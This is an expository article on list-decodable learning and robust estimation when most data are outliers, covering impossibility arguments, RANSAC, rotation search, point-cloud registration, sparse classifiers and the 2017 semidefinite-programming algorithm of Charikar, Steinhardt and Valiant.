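# Learning when most of the data are outliers: list-decodable learning and training separate models on subsets of the data

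## Why a corrupted majority rules out a single answer but not a short list

Robust statistics is the study of estimation from data that are partly wrong. Its classical methods assume that most of the data are sound. The median, the standard example, stays within the range of the sound values as long as they make up more than half of the set, no matter what the other values are. List-decodable learning drops that assumption and deals with datasets in which most points are errors, spam, records from another population or an attacker's fabrications. No method can guarantee a single correct answer from such data, so list-decodable methods return a short list of candidate answers and guarantee that at least one is accurate.

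*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) describes crowdsourcing as a natural application, since most of the participants may be unreliable. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) add that the same money often buys either a small, carefully checked dataset or a large, doubtful one, so it is useful to know how much can be learned from the doubtful one.

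A separate family of methods, easily confused with list-decodable methods, also splits the training set into disjoint parts, called shards. It trains one model on each shard and combines their predictions by vote. These ensembles protect a prediction against a small number of bad examples, but they offer no protection once bad examples are the majority.

### What the adversary may do

The learner receives n data points and the value of α, the fraction of them that are inliers. The inliers are independent draws from the distribution the learner wants to know about. The other (1 − α)n points are outliers, which can be arbitrary, and the learner is not told which points are inliers. In *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) let an adversary with unlimited computing power choose the outliers after inspecting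 the inliers. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) use the same model in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* and call such a dataset "α-pure". The case of interest is α below 1/2.

This adversary can add points but cannot remove any, a restriction that matters a lot when most of the data are corrupted. *Lecture 15* (Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang, 2026), a set of MIT course notes, describes a stronger adversary who sees the complete clean sample and then replaces points of his choice. Suppose the sample is 1,000 draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversary may replace 800 of them. If he keeps only the 200 largest, the remaining genuine points average about 1.4 instead of 0, which would mislead the learner even without any fake points.

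In a weaker model, each point comes independently from the true distribution with probability α and otherwise from some other fixed distribution, so the adversary cannot react to the sample. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, call this mixture Huber's contamination model, but Hopkins and colleagues use Huber's name for the replacement version, so a paper that uses the name could mean either model. The impossibility argument below needs only the mixture, so it also holds against the stronger adversaries.

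### The symmetry argument

When α = 1/2, as Charikar and colleagues observe, the outliers can follow the same distribution as the inliers but with a different mean. Suppose half of the points come from a bell curve around 0 and half from an identical bell curve around 100. The inliers could be the points around 0, with an adversary supplying the rest, or the reverse. Both cases produce the same datasets with the same probabilities, so a learner must behave identically in both. No estimate can be less than 50 away from both 0 and 100. The learner's chances of coming that close to the true mean in the two cases therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one case it fails at least half the time. More data does not help, and the adversary could make the error much larger by putting the second cluster at a million.

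A smaller α lets the adversary add more copies. If α = 1/k, he can add k − 1 clusters of the same size and shape as the true one, so all k clusters are equally good candidates for the truth. Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that the list must contain an approximation to every one of them. If the clusters are so far apart that one candidate can be accurate for only one of them, the same counting as before shows that a list of m candidates covers at most m of the k histories, and so succeeds with probability at most m/k in at least one history. For a success rate of 90% with k = 10, the list needs at least nine entries. When 1/α is not a whole number, the number of clusters is 1/α rounded down, so α = 0.3 gives three clusters, with a tenth of the points left over.

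Suppose α = 0.2 and 1,000 one-dimensional points form five clusters of 200, centred on 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, each with standard deviation 1. One of the clusters contains the inliers. The mean and median of all the points are both about 40, so if the inliers are the cluster at 0, both estimates miss by about 40 standard deviations. Picking the largest cluster doesn't help because all five are the same size, and an adversary who knew the rule could make it wrong every time by putting all 800 outliers in one cluster. But a list of the five cluster averages is sure to contain a good answer, since the average of the 200 inliers has a standard error of about 0.07.

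### Why the list can stay short

In one dimension, a simple rule prevents a cleverer adversary from forcing a much longer list than the one in the example. Luo and Gao use this rule when as little as 1% of the data is clean. Adapted to α = 0.2, it works as follows.

1. Call a number x a candidate if at least 17% of all points lie within distance 2 of x.
2. From the candidates, choose as many as possible such that any two are more than 4 apart.

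The true mean passes the first test because a bell curve keeps about 95% of its points within two standard deviations of its mean. That is about 191 of the 200 inliers, and the test requires only 170. The true mean is therefore a candidate, and some chosen number must lie within 4 of it, or else the rule could have added the true mean to its selection. The list has at most five numbers, because the windows around them do not overlap and each holds at least 17% of the data. Luo and Gao use a lower threshold, half of the guaranteed share of inliers, which at α = 0.2 would be 10% and would allow a list of ten.

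This holds wherever the adversary puts the 800 points. The general intuition, according to Charikar and colleagues, is that outliers resembling the inliers can bias the answer only a little, while outliers that would bias it a lot have to look different, so a clustering step can separate them.

In high dimensions the rule breaks down. A point from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve in d dimensions) lies about √d from its mean, so with d = 10,000 the typical inlier is 100 away and a ball of radius 2 around the true mean is empty. A short list still exists. Chen and colleagues give a brief proof, derived from the work of Diakonikolas and colleagues. With unlimited data, the density of the whole dataset would be known exactly. A possible mean μ is consistent with the data if this density is everywhere at least α times that of a Gaussian around μ. Suppose several consistent means are all at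 least 10√log(1/α) apart, which is about 12.7 for α = 0.2, and every location in space is assigned to the nearest of them. At least half of each Gaussian then lies in its own region, so each region holds at least α/2 of the data. The regions do not overlap and the data add up to 1, so there are at most 2/α such means. As the separation grows, the fraction of each Gaussian in its own region approaches 1 and the limit approaches 1/α, the minimum list length given by the symmetry argument.

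The proof only counts the possible answers and does not give a fast way to find them. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes the algorithmic side of the problem as much harder.

### The definition and its limits

Charikar and colleagues call a problem (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate to within error ε. For a mean μ and a list μ₁, …, μₘ, the smallest of the distances ‖μᵢ − μ‖ must be at most ε. The other entries may be wildly wrong, and the list does not indicate which entry is accurate. The ideal m is of order 1/α. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* also counts a length polynomial in 1/α, or even longer, as acceptable, provided that it does not grow with the dimension.

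There is a trade-off between the list length m and the error ε. Outliers can form distant clusters, but they can also lie at the edge of the true cluster and make its centre harder to locate. With a list of order 1/α and Gaussian inliers, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable ε is of order √log(1/α). If we assume only that the inliers have bounded variance, it is of order 1/√α. At α = 0.01, these are about 2.1 and 10, up to constant factors. The error therefore grows without bound as the inliers become rarer, whereas in ordinary robust statistics it shrinks towards zero as the data become cleaner.

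A short list guarantees only a rough answer, but Chen and colleagues showed that a longer list can restore the accuracy. For Gaussian inliers, the necessary and sufficient length is exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/ε²)), where Θ hides constant factors. This length doesn't depend on the dimension, which nobody had shown before. But for α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 259 times an unstated constant, so it is hard to call such a list short.

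### Where the idea comes from

The idea first appeared in work on clustering that had little to do with corrupted data. *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2008) studied how to group objects using only a score for how similar each pair is. The full version of the paper, *Clustering via Similarity Functions*, gives the example of a collection of documents about tennis, soccer, theoretical computer science and AI. Two documents have similarity 1 if they are on the same topic, 1/2 if they are on different sports or different computing topics, and 0 if one is about sports and the other about computing. If someone asks for three groups, merging the two sports and merging the two computing topics are both right, and the scores give no basis for choosing between them.

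Balcan and colleagues therefore let the algorithm output a short list of clusterings, at least one of which must have low error, and leave the choice to an expert or a later test. They also show that the shortest such list can have 2^(k/2) entries for k groups, or 1,024 for twenty groups, even under the strong condition that every object is more similar to all members of its own group than to anything outside it.

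Their results tolerated some adversarial data, but Charikar and colleagues note that the tolerable share was only of order 1/k and that the list length became meaningless in high dimensions. Charikar and colleagues extended the model to a corrupted majority, and the extended model is still linked to clustering. In a mixture of k populations, any one can be treated as the inliers and the rest as outliers, so a list guaranteed to contain a good estimate of the inliers' mean must contain one for every population. *List-Decodable Subspace Recovery* (2020) accordingly describes list-decodable learning as a strict generalisation of clustering.

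The term "list-decodable" comes from coding theory. An error-correcting code turns each message into a longer codeword, so that a receiver can repair a few damaged symbols by finding the nearest codeword. Too much damage makes the nearest codeword ambiguous. If 0000 stands for "no" and 1111 for "yes", the received word 0011 is equally close to both. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020) traces the remedy to Elias in 1957 and Wozencraft in 1958, who had the decoder return every message that could have led to the received word. The learner is somewhat worse off than the decoder because it has to work with data that no one designed, whereas engineers can design codewords to lie far apart.

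### A few trusted points

Outside information can allow the learner to choose one answer instead of keeping several. Charikar and colleagues introduced semi-verified learning for this purpose. The learner receives the same n untrusted points, of which an unknown αn are inliers, and a trusted set of k points known to come from the true distribution. The trusted set may be far too small to learn from directly. In the five-cluster example, a single verified point with the value 41.3 identifies the cluster at 40, and the 200 points of that cluster then give a much better estimate of the mean than the verified point alone.

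A method for either model can be turned into a method for the other. Given a list of m candidates, Charikar and colleagues expect about log m verified points to be enough to pick out the right one. Conversely, if a method needs k verified points and none are available, one can run it on many groups of k points drawn from the untrusted data. A group contains only inliers with probability about α^k, so on the order of (1/α)^k groups are likely to include a clean one. For α = 0.2, that is 125 groups when k = 3 and nearly ten million when k = 10.

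### Three ways to split the data

Splitting a bad dataset may produce some clean shards, depending on how the data are split.

If 100,000 points with α = 0.2 are split at random into 100 shards of 1,000, each shard receives about 200 inliers, with a standard deviation of about 13, so practically every shard has between 150 and 250. The chance that a given shard has a majority of inliers is below 10⁻⁹⁶, and the chance that it contains no outliers is below 10⁻⁶⁹⁸. Every shard is therefore a smaller copy of the original problem. If the points form five equal clusters around 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, each shard contains points from all five, its median lies near 40, and combining the 100 medians also gives about 40. Only subsets of a few points have a realistic chance of containing no outliers, which is why some methods draw very many of them.

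Splitting the data helps more if the same 100,000 points come from 100 sources with 1,000 points each, and 20 of the sources are honest. The inlier fraction is still 0.2, but splitting by source yields 20 entirely clean shards and 80 entirely bad ones. A mean computed from a clean shard has a standard error of only 0.03 standard deviations, but the learner still does not know which shards are clean. The 80 dishonest sources can outvote the honest ones, or they can form four groups of 20, each as internally consistent as the honest group. In the second case, the symmetry argument applies to sources as it did to points, and the learner again needs a list of five. The advantage also depends on the source labels. If an attacker can add four bad points for each good one in every source, every shard is 80% bad, as in the random split.

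The third rule computes each point's shard number from its content with a fixed hash function, a formula that always sends the same input to the same number. No point's placement then depends on any other point. Adding one bad point affects one shard and leaves the other 99 unchanged, whereas reshuffling the enlarged dataset could move every point. So r bad points affect at most r shards. With ten bad points, at least 90 shards stay clean, which helps a vote among models trained on the shards. But 50 bad points, just 0.05% of the 100,000 points, can affect half of the shards if each lands in a different one. With 100 bad points, the bound no longer guarantees any clean shards, and a dataset with α = 0.2 has 80,000 outliers.

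Splitting alone therefore does not overcome a corrupted majority. Splitting by source helps most because the source labels add information that the points do not contain, but even then corrupted shards outnumber honest ones four to one.

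## Fitting a model to many small random subsets

Random sample consensus, or RANSAC, fits a model to each of many very small random subsets, in the hope that at least one contains no outliers. Fischler and Bolles (1981) introduced it in *Random Sample Consensus* to determine a camera's position from the landmarks visible in its picture. Software that detects landmarks sometimes places one slightly off, and averaging can smooth out this error. It also sometimes mistakes another object for the landmark, which can produce an error of any size.

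RANSAC is still used in computer vision. *Mira-Scene* (2026), a method for reconstructing 3D scenes, uses it to place objects. Compared with ordinary least-squares alignment, RANSAC improved the overlap between reconstructed and true objects by about 13.4%. Most of the matches in that application are fairly accurate, but RANSAC can cope with much worse data.

### Draw, fit, count, repeat

Suppose that k points determine the model completely, as two points determine a line and three determine a circle. RANSAC then works as follows.

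1. Draw k points at random.
2. Fit the model exactly to those k points.
3. Count the points in the whole dataset that lie within a chosen tolerance of the model. They form its consensus set.
4. Repeat many times and keep the model with the largest consensus set.
5. Refit the model to its whole consensus set, for example by least squares.

The original version also stops early if a consensus set reaches a preset size.

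Fischler and Bolles compare RANSAC with an older method on seven points: (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,2), (3,3), (4,4) and a gross error at (10,2). The older method fits a line to all the points by least squares, deletes the point that fits worst, and repeats until every remaining point is within the tolerance, here 0.8. The gross error tilts the first line so much that (4,4) fits worst. The method deletes (4,4), then (3,3), then (0,0), and stops with the gross error still in the set. RANSAC has only 21 pairs of points to try. The line through (0,0) and (4,4) passes within 0.8 of all six good points, whereas no line through the gross error and a good point passes within 0.8 of more than three of the seven.

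### The number of draws

A draw of k points is clean with probability about α^k, so all of N independent draws contain at least one outlier with probability (1 − α^k)^N. To have at least one clean draw with probability p, set this equal to 1 − p and solve for N:

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − α^k)

For p = 0.99 this gives the following numbers of draws.

| Inlier fraction | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
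|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 35 | 72 | 4,714 | 5.8 × 10³⁰ |
| α = 0.2 | 574 | 2,876 | 45 million | 3.6 × 10⁷⁰ |
| α = 0.1 | 4,603 | 46,050 | 46 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, although a larger dataset makes each count in step 3 slower. A computer that tests a million models per second would need 45 seconds for α = 0.2 and k = 10, and about 10⁵⁷ years for k = 100. Since k is usually close to the number of unknowns in the model, the method is impractical for a linear regression with 100 coefficients. This is why RANSAC mostly suits low-dimensional problems, as Carlone (2022) notes in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*.

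Drawing a clean subset takes 1/α^k attempts on average, or 625 for α = 0.2 and k = 4. The standard deviation is about as large as the average, so Fischler and Bolles suggest allowing two or three times as many attempts. Allowing twice the average leaves about a 14% chance of never drawing a clean subset, and three times leaves about 5%. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 4.6 times the average.

Even these numbers are somewhat optimistic, because a draw of only inliers can still give a poor model. If two inliers lie close together, a small measurement error in either one can greatly change the slope of the line through them. The tolerance in step 3 therefore has to allow for errors in the fitted model as well as in the points.

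### Keeping every candidate

RANSAC would be a list-decodable learner if it returned every model it fitted instead of counting inliers to choose one. This is the reduction by Charikar and colleagues from the previous section, which gives a list of order (1/α)^k candidates. The reduction works with any method that can learn from k clean points, even if the fit isn't exact. It also makes no assumption about the outliers, because they cannot change the probability that a draw avoids them.

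However, the list is long. For α = 0.2 and k = 4, it has at least 625 entries, compared with the five that the symmetry argument shows are necessary. Estimating a mean in high dimensions takes a much longer list. The average of k inliers from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions misses the true mean by about √(d/k), so when d = 10,000, an error of 1 requires k = 10,000 inliers. The list would then have about 10^6990 entries, even though a list of order 1/α exists.

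Verified points do not make the method worthwhile either. Choosing among m candidates takes log m verified points, up to a constant factor. For a list of (1/α)^k candidates, that is k·log(1/α), or about 1.6k at α = 0.2, but k verified points would have been enough to fit the model directly. RANSAC does not need verified points because it uses the untrusted data to choose among the candidates.

### When counting agreement works

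To choose a model by consensus, Fischler and Bolles assume that a given point is less likely to fit a wrong model than the right one. They write y for the probability that a point fits a wrong model, and concede that there is no general way to determine it. If y is below 0.5, they argue, the probability that five points beyond the k drawn to fit the model all agree with a wrong model is at most 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so a consensus set of k + 5 points is convincing. But that calculation applies to five particular points. In a set of 1,000 points, a wrong model with y = 0.02 fits about 20 by chance, so the required size of the consensus set has to grow with the dataset.

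Scattered outliers easily satisfy the assumption. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 points lie along a line and the other 800 are spread evenly over a square. If the strip within tolerance of any line covers about 2% of the square, a typical wrong line has about 20 points within tolerance, while the true line has its 200 inliers and about 16 outliers. Counting these points still identifies the true line with only 50 inliers, when it has about 69 points and a typical wrong line still has about 20. A corrupted majority is harmless here as long as the outliers do not concentrate along another line.

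If 300 of the 800 outliers lie along a second line, about 310 points fit the false line and about 210 fit the true one. Drawing more pairs does not help, because both points of a random pair lie on the false line with probability 9% and on the true line with probability 4%. At α = 0.2, an attacker only needs to place slightly more than 20% of the data on a false line, and the remaining outliers can be anywhere.

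Such agreement also arises without an attacker. Carlone gives the example of a robot that estimates its own motion by tracking points in its camera image. If a large moving object fills most of the view, most of the tracked points lie on the object and move together, and the robot computes its motion relative to the object instead of the ground.

One remedy is to keep several models. Fisher (2002), in *The RANSAC (Random Sample Consensus) Algorithm*, advises removing the points that fit the first model and running RANSAC again if the data contain more than one structure. This yields at most five models if each accepted model must account for at least 17% of the original points. The threshold must be a little below α because removing the points near a false line also removes the few inliers that lie there. The result is a short list of models, and we cannot tell from the data which one is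 the ground and which is the moving object.

### List-decodable regression for a robot's camera

Carlone applied list-decodable regression to this kind of problem without random draws. His test case is rotation search, where each measurement is a pair of 3D vectors and the task is to find the rotation that maps the first vector of each inlier pair to the second, apart from noise. Each measurement depends linearly on the nine entries of the rotation matrix, so the task is a linear regression with the constraint that the answer must be a rotation.

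SLIDE (Sparse List-Decodable Estimation) adapts an earlier polynomial-time regression algorithm. It gives each measurement a variable that is 1 for an inlier and 0 for an outlier, and looks for rotations that fit a share α of the measurements. Searching all combinations would take too long, so SLIDE solves a convex approximation of the problem. It then extracts one estimate per measurement from the solution and moves each estimate to the nearest valid rotation, so 50 measurements produce a list of 50 rotations.

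Carlone compared SLIDE with truncated least squares, which returns a single answer and caps the penalty for each measurement, so a distant outlier is penalized no more than a moderate one. He used 50 synthetic measurements and outlier rates from 10% to 90%, with ten runs at each rate. With random outliers, truncated least squares remained accurate even at extreme rates. SLIDE also did well as long as there were enough inliers, but at the 90% rate only five of the 50 measurements were inliers.

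The results changed when all the outliers followed a second, false rotation. Truncated least squares found the true rotation when outliers made up less than 50% of the measurements and the false one above that. SLIDE's mean error stayed below 4° at 80% outliers. In a harder example, similar to the five equal clusters in the previous section, five different rotations each generated 20% of the measurements, and SLIDE recovered all five to within 2.6°.

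These errors are for the best entry in the list. Carlone identified it by comparing the entries with the true rotation, which a robot would not know. A list of 50 is also ten times longer than necessary at α = 0.2, and Carlone suggests clustering the estimates to shorten it. The theory doesn't explain the accuracy, because a condition of the proof failed in his tests whenever outliers exceeded 50%. The proof also requires solving a larger convex problem than current solvers could handle.

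SLIDE took three minutes on average for 50 measurements, whereas many robotics applications need more than 20 answers per second. Fifty measurements contain only 19,600 triples, so a computer could fit a rotation to every triple and cluster the results much faster. The experiments show that the convex method can find several answers at once, but they do not show an advantage over fitting small subsets on a problem of this size. An advantage would have to come from problems with a larger k, but Carlone reports that even the simplified convex problem is too big to solve for many of those.

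### Recent results at 90% outliers and above

Most recent work in this area concerns point-cloud registration, which means aligning two 3D scans of the same scene. Software first proposes matches between points in the two scans, and most of the matches may be wrong. Three correct matches determine the alignment, so k = 3.

*Sim(3)-TurboReg* (2026) tested several methods on scans whose relative scale was also unknown, with 320 trials at each outlier rate. At 90% outliers, RANSAC with a limit of 1,000 draws failed in 80 trials. The formula predicts that 1,000 draws miss every clean triple 37% of the time, somewhat more than the observed failure rate of 25%, and that 99% confidence of drawing one takes about 4,600 draws. A version allowed to run longer always returned an estimate, with a rotation error of about 0.5°, but took 13 times as long as the paper's own method. TEASER++, an established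 method designed to withstand many outliers, had a rotation error of 121.3°, close to the average of about 126° for a rotation chosen at random. TEASER++ estimates the scale separately, and its scale estimate was already wrong at 80% outliers.

Other methods reduce the number of draws by choosing the triples more carefully. One is TLP, from *Robust Single-Parameter Point Cloud Registration using Truncated Lp Functions* (Lee, Vandewalle and Civera, 2026). Moving a rigid object does not change the distances within it, so if two matches are both correct, the distance between their points is the same in both scans. TLP scores each match by how well it agrees with the others in this way, and gives more weight to agreement with matches that themselves have strong support. It then tries triples of the highest-scoring matches first and chooses among the fitted alignments by counting inliers, as RANSAC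 does.

At α = 0.02, random triples would require about 576,000 draws for 99% confidence, but 35 draws would be enough if the ranking produced a pool that was half inliers. TLP handles thousands of matches in less than a second on average, and Lee and colleagues report that, with a single adjustable setting, it is more accurate than other methods. After 1,500 triples, it accepts an alignment if the number of matches supporting it is at least ten or 0.1% of all matches, whichever is greater. Such a low threshold is safe only if wrong matches rarely agree by accident. Matches on a moving object also preserve the distances between them, so they would pass the ranking and could still outnumber the matches that support the correct alignment.

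Very large datasets pose a different problem, because every candidate has to be checked against all the points. *Non-Minimal Sampling and Consensus for Prohibitively Large Datasets* (2026) finds that RANSAC and its variants are highly effective for moderate amounts of data and manageable outlier rates, but that beyond those limits many existing methods become too slow or much less accurate. Its method, NONSAC, draws larger subsets and runs an existing robust estimator on each. Since these subsets are no cleaner than random shards, the estimator has to tolerate the outliers.

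### Sparse classifiers from every small subset

Enumerating small subsets also works for some classifiers. *Personalized Prediction by Learning Halfspace Reference Classes under Well-Behaved Distribution* (Huang and Juba, 2025) describes such a method for sparse linear classifiers. A sparse linear classifier takes a weighted sum of at most s of the d available attributes and answers yes if the sum reaches a threshold. With s = 2, a doctor can follow how the classifier reached its answer. The inliers are examples that one unknown sparse classifier labels perfectly, and the outliers have arbitrary labels.

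The algorithm takes m examples and goes through every choice of s examples and s attributes. Each choice gives s equations in s unknown weights. These equations require each chosen example to lie exactly on the edge of the range allowed for its label. The algorithm solves them and adds the resulting classifier to the list.

This works because some set of s inliers determines a classifier that labels every inlier in the sample correctly. Each inlier puts a linear constraint on the weights, and the weights that satisfy all the constraints form a region with flat sides. The classifier is a corner of this region, and exhaustive enumeration eventually tries the s inliers that determine it, with the right attributes. In RANSAC almost any clean subset is good enough, but here most clean subsets give a classifier that mislabels other inliers, so the algorithm cannot stop after drawing a few of them.

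The length of the list and the running time are both of order (md)^s, where m is the number of examples. To reach error ε on the inliers with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm needs m to be of order (s·log d + log(1/δ))/(αε). Since m is proportional to 1/α, the list still grows as (1/α)^s, and it also grows with the number of attributes. Both the length and the running time are polynomial for a fixed small s but quickly become impractical. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 attributes, Huang and Juba ran the list learner on only 48 of the 379 training examples, which gives about 2.1 million combinations for s = 2. Using all 379 examples would have given 129 million, and using s = 3 with the 48 examples would have given about 3 billion.

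Huang and Juba again choose from the list by agreement with the data. On the breast-cancer data, the classifier with the best accuracy on the whole training set had a test error of 7.9%. Their main method chooses a classifier separately for each patient. It pairs each classifier with a region of the data that contains the patient and where the classifier does well, and uses the pair with the lowest error. This reduced the test error to 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for logistic regression using all the attributes. On a thyroid dataset with 20 attributes, the three errors were 5.8%, 3.8% and 2.0%. These are ordinary medical datasets without planted outliers, so the experiments test whether a simple rule can fit part of a population and do not measure resistance to an attacker.

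## The 2017 algorithm that gives every data point its own parameters

Drawing random subsets is impractical for models with more than about ten unknowns. The algorithm in *Learning from Untrusted Data* fits all the points together instead of looking for a clean subset. It gives each point its own parameters, then uses the way these cluster to produce a short list of candidate answers. Charikar and colleagues knew of only two earlier works with general guarantees against a corrupted majority: one on finding subspaces, and an early version of their own paper on detecting communities in networks. The 2017 algorithm was the first efficient one to cover a broad class of problems.

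### One parameter vector per point

Each data point i has a loss function f_i(w), which measures how badly the parameters w fit that point. For mean estimation, the loss is half the squared distance, ½‖w − x_i‖². For linear regression, it is the squared prediction error. All the functions must be convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. αn of the functions come from the inliers, and the adversary chooses the rest. The learner searches a ball of radius r for the parameters w* that minimise f̄, the average loss over the inliers' distribution.

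The usual approach is to find the single w with the lowest total loss, but one extreme outlier can move that w a long way. If each point has its own vector w_i, an outlier cannot directly affect the vectors of the inliers. With complete freedom, however, each w_i in mean estimation would simply equal x_i, and the learner would have gained nothing. The algorithm therefore adds a penalty that keeps the vectors in a small common region:

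minimise Σ c_i f_i(w_i) + λ·tr(Y), subject to w_i w_iᵀ ⪯ Y for every i

The matrix Y describes an ellipsoid centred on the origin, and every w_i must lie inside it. The trace tr(Y) is the sum of the squared lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, so the objective penalises larger ellipsoids, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The weights c_i all start at 1. The optimization problem is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that computers can solve in polynomial time.

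Penalising the trace favours vectors that gather at a few centres over vectors that follow the noise in individual points. Suppose that five clusters in 10,000 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that their centres lie 100 from the origin in five perpendicular directions. An ellipsoid that reaches all five centres needs five semi-axes of length 100, so its trace is 50,000. For every w_i to equal its own data point, the ellipsoid would have to extend about 100 in all 10,000 directions, because the noise in a single point has length of about √10,000. Its trace would then be about 100 million.

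### Down-weighting points without neighbours

The penalty cannot constrain an outlier with a very steep loss. Charikar and colleagues give the example of 10¹⁰⁰‖w − t‖², where the adversary picks the target t. Moving w_i towards t reduces this loss so much that the reduction outweighs the penalty for almost any enlargement of the ellipsoid. The algorithm therefore compares each point with its neighbours and repeats the following steps.

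1. Solve the program with the current weights, and stop if the trace is at most 6r²/α.
2. For each point i, consider all weighted averages of the n solutions in which no solution has a weight above 2/(αn). Find the average that gives point i the lowest loss.
3. Let z_i be the difference between that loss and the loss of the point's own solution.
4. Multiply each c_i by 1 − z_i/z_max, where z_max is the largest z_i among points that still have weight, and return to step 1.

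With n = 1,000 and α = 0.2, the limit in step 2 spreads each average over at least 100 solutions. A lone distant outlier doesn't have that many solutions near its own, so its z_i is large and it loses weight. Fifty outliers clustered far from the other points also have large z_i, because they can supply only half of the average. But 200 outliers around a false centre have enough neighbours to keep their weight. They do little harm to the inliers' solutions but add another candidate to the list, which is unavoidable by the symmetry argument.

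The algorithm removes weight mostly from outliers. The average of the inliers' solutions is one of the options in step 2 and suits most inliers well, so if the ellipsoid is still too large, its size must mostly benefit outliers. Charikar and colleagues prove that inliers account for at most a fraction α/2 of the weight removed in any round. In the example, removing all 800 outliers would therefore take at most 89 of the inliers' 200 units of weight. Each round also reduces at least one weight to zero, so the process ends after at most 900 rounds.

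At α = 0.2, the final trace is at most 30r², compared with 10,000r² for the whole ball in 10,000 dimensions. The ellipsoid contains the weighted average of the inliers' solutions. The expected loss of this average exceeds that of w* by at most 18Sr/√α, where S measures how much the inliers vary. The learner cannot compute the average without knowing which points are inliers, but it can search for a good solution within the ellipsoid, which is a much smaller region than the ball.

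### What the inliers must satisfy

Subtracting the gradient of f̄ from the gradient of each inlier's loss gives the αn columns of a matrix. S is the largest singular value of this matrix divided by √(αn), maximized over all w in the ball. In mean estimation, S is the inliers' standard deviation around the true mean in the direction where they vary most. For a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions and enough data, S is close to 1, even though a typical inlier is about 100 away from the mean. The error bound can therefore stay the same as the dimension grows. The adversary cannot change S. The formula for λ contains S, which the learner cannot measure, so the learner has to assume a bound on it.

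The dependence on the direction of greatest variation is unavoidable. Charikar and colleagues prove that for α = 0.2, even a list of about a million candidates can miss the mean of a Gaussian at least half the time, by a quarter of the standard deviation in the Gaussian's 21st most variable direction.

A few repeated or extreme inliers can make S large even when the underlying variance is small. Suppose each inlier has one non-zero coordinate, chosen at random from 10,000, with the value 100 or −100. Every coordinate then has variance 1. But among 10,000 such inliers, some coordinate is typically non-zero in six or seven, so the sample variance in that direction is six or seven. This excess grows with the dimension. A classical result by Rudelson (1999) bounds the sample variance only on average, at about σ² log n, where σ² is the largest variance in any direction.

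Charikar and colleagues show that a minority of the samples causes this problem. If n is at least d, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−n/64) some subset of at least half the samples has variance at most 24σ² in every direction. The proof goes through the samples one at a time and accepts a sample only if the running total of variation stays below a barrier, which rises by a fixed amount with each acceptance. The learner doesn't need to find this subset. The rejected inliers can count as outliers, and the algorithm assumes nothing about outliers.

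A simpler argument, which ignores running time, shows why limited variation is enough. A set of at least αn points is stable if the mean of every subset of at least ½α²n of them lies within ε of the mean of the whole set. Suppose we collect stable sets, any two sharing at most ½α²n points, until no more can be added. The collection will contain at most 2/α sets. If the inliers are stable, they must share at least ½α²n points with one of the collected sets, since otherwise they could be added to the collection. The mean of the shared points is within ε of both sets' means, so the collected set's mean is within 2ε of the inliers' mean.

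For 1,000 points and α = 0.2, the list has at most ten entries. Outliers can form stable sets of their own, but they cannot make the inliers unstable. Searching for stable sets is hard because 1,000 points have more than 10²¹⁵ subsets of size 200. The semidefinite program avoids this search but requires a cruder condition, a bound on S, which guarantees stability with ε of order S/√α. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, developed the stability argument into a general theory and weakened the requirement of bounded variance to bounded first moments.

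### From an ellipsoid to a short list

To produce a list, the algorithm needs strongly convex losses, such as the squared distance, which curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. In mean estimation, nearly all the inliers' solutions then lie within about √(rσ/√α) of the true mean. If r is 10,000σ and α = 0.2, that is about 150σ, up to a constant factor. The algorithm can therefore divide the solutions into clusters and run again on each cluster with a smaller radius.

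They are hard to divide safely because outliers may fill the gaps between clusters, and a badly placed boundary could split the inliers. Charikar and colleagues use a padded decomposition, a random partition that Fakcharoenphol and colleagues introduced in 2003. If the inliers' solutions are all within distance s of one another, the decomposition works as follows.

1. Draw a whole number k at random between 2 and some maximum.
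2. Pick a random point as a centre, and make one piece out of all the remaining points within distance ks of it.
3. Repeat step 2 with the same k until no points remain.

A piece splits the inliers only if its boundary passes through them, so its centre must lie in a thin shell about ks away from them. To make this likely for every k, the adversary would have to multiply the number of points within reach of the inliers by a large factor each time k goes up by one. But this number starts at αn or more and cannot exceed n. With α = 0.2, a maximum k of 14 is enough to keep all the inliers in one piece with probability at least 7/8.

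One partition can still fail, so the algorithm draws many. It reruns the program on every piece and keeps, for each point, a solution that is close to at least half of the solutions found for that point. It then halves the radius and starts again. Once the radius is small enough, it chooses centres whose surrounding balls do not overlap and each contain at least (1 − ε)αn solutions, where ε is now the share of inliers it may lose. This limits the list to 1/((1 − ε)α) entries, or five for α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1.

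The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is very slow. For a failure probability of 1%, the first round alone needs about 600 partitions, and every piece may require solving hundreds of semidefinite programs. In 10,000 dimensions, the matrix Y has about 50 million distinct entries. Charikar and colleagues ran no experiments, so the only evidence for the method is proofs.

### Results compared with methods for cleaner data

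For mean estimation, the algorithm needs about d/α points and returns a list whose length is of order 1/α. The best estimate in the list has an error of order σ√(log(2/α)/α). Ignoring an unstated constant factor, this is 3.4σ at α = 0.2 and 23σ at α = 0.01. When the inliers are known only to have bounded variance, this error is within a factor of √log(2/α) of the best possible.

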